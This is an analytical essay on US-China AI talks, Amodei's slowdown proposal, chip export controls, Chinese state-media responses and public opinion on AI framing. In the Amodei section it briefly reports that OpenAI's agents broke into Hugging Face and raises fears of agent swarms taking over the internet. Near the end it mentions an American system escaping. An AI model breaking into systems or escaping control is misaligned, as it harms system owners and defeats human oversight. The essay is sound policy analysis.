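Some former senior American officials argue that talks on AI would serve US national security even if they produced nothing beyond dialogue. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché in Beijing, called them a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint", according to Chow. She argued that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. This reasoning does not depend on China being friendly or honest. It helps the case for talks in Washington but may hurt that case in Beijing, where an official could reasonably conclude that the Americans were coming to spy.

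Other officials use security arguments both for competing and for talking. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy official, told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". In the same testimony, Beall (2025) promised that America would beat China commercially and militarily, and supported a narrow dialogue that might lead to a deal if each side could verify it. Tarun Chhabra helped lead the American delegation to the Geneva talks in 2024 and later joined Anthropic. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told senators that leadership in AI would help decide whether the technology promotes democracy or authoritarianism.

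The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, based its argument more on the threat the two countries share. Before the September talks, it urged both governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought ignoring the opportunity would be more foolish than exploring it.

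These arguments can persuade people who would dismiss an appeal to goodwill. They also limit the kinds of cooperation people will support. Someone who wants talks in order to learn about Chinese AI has a reason to send diplomats to a meeting, but not necessarily to give Chinese engineers a useful safety method.

### Amodei's two requests

Dario Amodei made both kinds of argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

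His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and deal with the difficulty of checking compliance.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls through data centres abroad.

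The size of the American lead connects the two requests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. On this reasoning, a seven-month lead would let American companies spend up to seven more months on safety before China drew level. If chip controls widened the lead to 18 months, the companies could spend up to 18 months, but they could slow down further only if China cooperated by slowing down too.

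Cooperation would be hard to negotiate because China would have to help a country that was openly trying to keep it behind. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that this contradicted the call for cooperation. The two aims are logically compatible, though, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while competing in almost everything else.

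In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of throttling China to win limits that bind both countries. That works only if Washington is prepared to hold back or relax the threatened measures in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If Salib is right, refusing ever to trade those controls away would remove one of the best reasons China could have to slow down.

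Anthropic predicted the opposite in a policy paper published in May, arguing that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety once it has secured its advantage in computing power. It is not yet clear which prediction is right. In September, China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel while the chip controls were still in place, but neither promise limits anyone's AI development.

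### How Beijing answered

China's foreign ministry said that fearmongering and confrontation would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to ABC News. A *Global Times* editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), went further. It accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance and said that shutting China out of innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The state newspaper was therefore opposing the chip controls on safety grounds, which Amodei had also used to support them.

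Two researchers told the *Global Times* that Amodei had commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's products. Liu Shaoshan, who leads robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and used to work with Amodei, said that a company that persuades people AI will decide national security becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so the motive is plausible. But China wants the chips, so its state press also has a motive to discredit anyone who would withhold them, and neither motive shows who is right about the danger.

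According to the *Global Times*, China's commerce ministry complained about American "technological hegemony in AI" days before the essay came out, in response to the American distillation charges. Stan misdates the complaint by presenting it as a reply to the essay.

This suspicion predated the essay. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had called the company's May policy paper "inexplicably ill-timed" for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue. Western critics, by contrast, attacked Amodei for being too soft. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

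In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci worried about the essay's tone. He thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger", and suggested talking instead about what both countries stand to lose. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, which criticises an earlier essay by Amodei, raises the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival sees preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. These are reasonable worries, but Trump and Xi announced their AI dialogue less than two weeks after the September essay. Harsh words from a company executive did not prevent the dialogue, though the same words from a president might have.

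### The report on data centres

A few weeks after the Sanders panel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published a report alleging that actors linked to China were amplifying American opposition to data centres. Its author, Sam Lyman, is a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, according to the news site Domino Theory. The idea was already circulating among Republicans. In March, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said that China could use America's free press to stop data centres being built.

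Lyman offers two main kinds of evidence. Chinese state media warn American readers that data centres harm the environment and the economy, while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," Lyman writes. He also says that left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American millionaire in Shanghai, repeat Chinese Communist Party positions on data centres and export controls. These groups include the think tank Tricontinental and the anti-war group Code Pink. He bases the link to Beijing on a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, which placed Singham's organisations in a global network of Chinese propaganda.

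This is good evidence of what Beijing would like Americans to believe, but weak evidence that Beijing changed anyone's mind. To show that it did, Lyman would need to find, for example, that opposition grew faster among people who had seen the material than among similar people who had not. Domino Theory faults the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation. The technology scholar Samm Sacks said that Chinese state media were probably exploiting complaints that already existed in the United States.

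Americans have their own reasons to complain about data centres. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American electricity market, estimated in 2025 that demand from data centres had added about $9 billion to one year's cost of reserving power. Customers pay for much of that through their bills. Someone, probably in China, also tried to exploit the issue through the covert accounts that OpenAI banned, but had little success.

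Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the accusation was also bad politics. He wrote that telling hundreds of millions of Americans "Your opinions were paid for by the CCP" would not win them over. American companies also have hidden influence. Domino Theory cites a *Wired* report that a non-profit linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir was paying social media personalities to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". Many viewers would not have known they were watching paid political messages.

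### Does talk of a race cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who fear that a rival will win have less patience for slow public debate about how to use AI well, and they start to see collaboration as helping an enemy. Such talk can also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

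The "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed about a thousand long-range missiles. The false alarm was only one cause of that buildup, so the case supports the argument without proving it.

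*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) applied the argument to the United States and China. It found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI, and warned that American policy that assumed such a race could create one. Some people who favour competition agree with part of this. At the Hill and Valley Forum, Shyam Sankar of Palantir said that the Chinese treat AI as something to use for economic advantage, while American laboratories are "obsessed" with AGI.

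The argument that China is not racing to build AGI is weaker for Chinese companies than for the Chinese government. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal, and Moonshot's models now compete closely with the best American ones. A shortage of chips may also make a government look less ambitious than it is. American officials who wait for proof that Beijing is racing may get it too late to respond. The case for calmer language is therefore stronger than the case for ignoring China.

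### What surveys show about framing

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of framing in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others also read a message about staying ahead of China, the risk of an arms race causing a catastrophic accident, or humanity's common interests. All respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of America's advantage. The examples of cooperation included joint work between American and Chinese AI laboratories.

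On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. The message about accidents reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but none of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a few patriotic sentences turn Americans against working with China. But every group had read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the race framing. Reading one short text is also very different from hearing years of speeches. Americans' opinion of China has also worsened, from 47% unfavourable in 2018 to 77% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

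Falcucci cites a study showing that negative descriptions of an adversary increase public resistance to cooperating against common threats, but he does not name it or give its numbers. He also notes that the study concerned the public rather than the leaders who make the decisions.

Polls of the general public show that many Americans want both AI safety and a lead over other countries. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In a poll by Gregory Ferenstein and academic researchers,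 quoted by Domino Theory, 77% of technology founders wanted America to accelerate AI as quickly as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats.

The wording of a poll question can strongly influence the answers. In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to racing for powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents may have been choosing security. None of these polls asked whether Americans would still support a specific project, such as joint tests with a Chinese institute, after hearing the risks.

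### Four questions for a security claim

Since securitisation theory cannot show whether a threat is real, a listener needs some other way to judge a security claim. Rita Floyd, a political theorist, proposed moral conditions for treating an issue as a security matter in *The Morality of Security* (2019), including a real threat and a proportionate response. Four plainer questions cover much of the same ground:

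1. What exactly is at risk?
2. By what path would the harm happen?
3. What would happen under the realistic alternative?
4. Would a narrower remedy work as well?

Amodei justifies the chip controls by claiming that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese developers might lose control of a powerful system because they neglect precautions, and that China might use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

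One careless developer with a powerful model might be enough to cause an accident, but military domination would take many more steps. China would have to turn better models into better weapons, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units, and its opponents would have to fail to respond. Bauschard asks whether the advantage would hold outside a benchmark and outlast the next model release. Chips would help China with several of these steps, but the claim that they would lead to military domination is incomplete without the others.

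Without the controls, China would have more chips, but the controls may also create dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing could attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A wider American lead might therefore reduce one danger and increase another, and nobody has good estimates of either.

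A narrower rule banning sales only to the Chinese military would be hard to enforce, because chips are easy to resell. Munis reports that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Amodei's claim therefore supports broad chip controls fairly well, but it doesn't justify withholding every safety method. If careless Chinese developers are part of the danger, a method that helps them control their systems without making those systems much more capable would make Americans safer.

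The same questions apply to the warning by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become a way to contain China. The threat would be to China's technological development, and it is plausible. American officials could use the talks to learn where Chinese developers lack computing power and then aim new controls there, or to promote standards that only companies with plenty of chips could meet. Chu has said openly that talks can reveal vulnerabilities to exploit.

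Staying away from the talks would not protect China from US export controls. The United States introduced the main ones in 2022, before the two governments had held any talks on AI, and tightened them again in November 2026, while the new dialogue was under way. If China refused to talk, it would also lose the chance of an early warning when an American system escapes. Chinese officials can instead attend, decline to answer questions about chips, and ask for a written promise that neither side will use incident reports to enforce export controls. They could not fully verify such a promise, so they would still have to be careful about what they put in a report.
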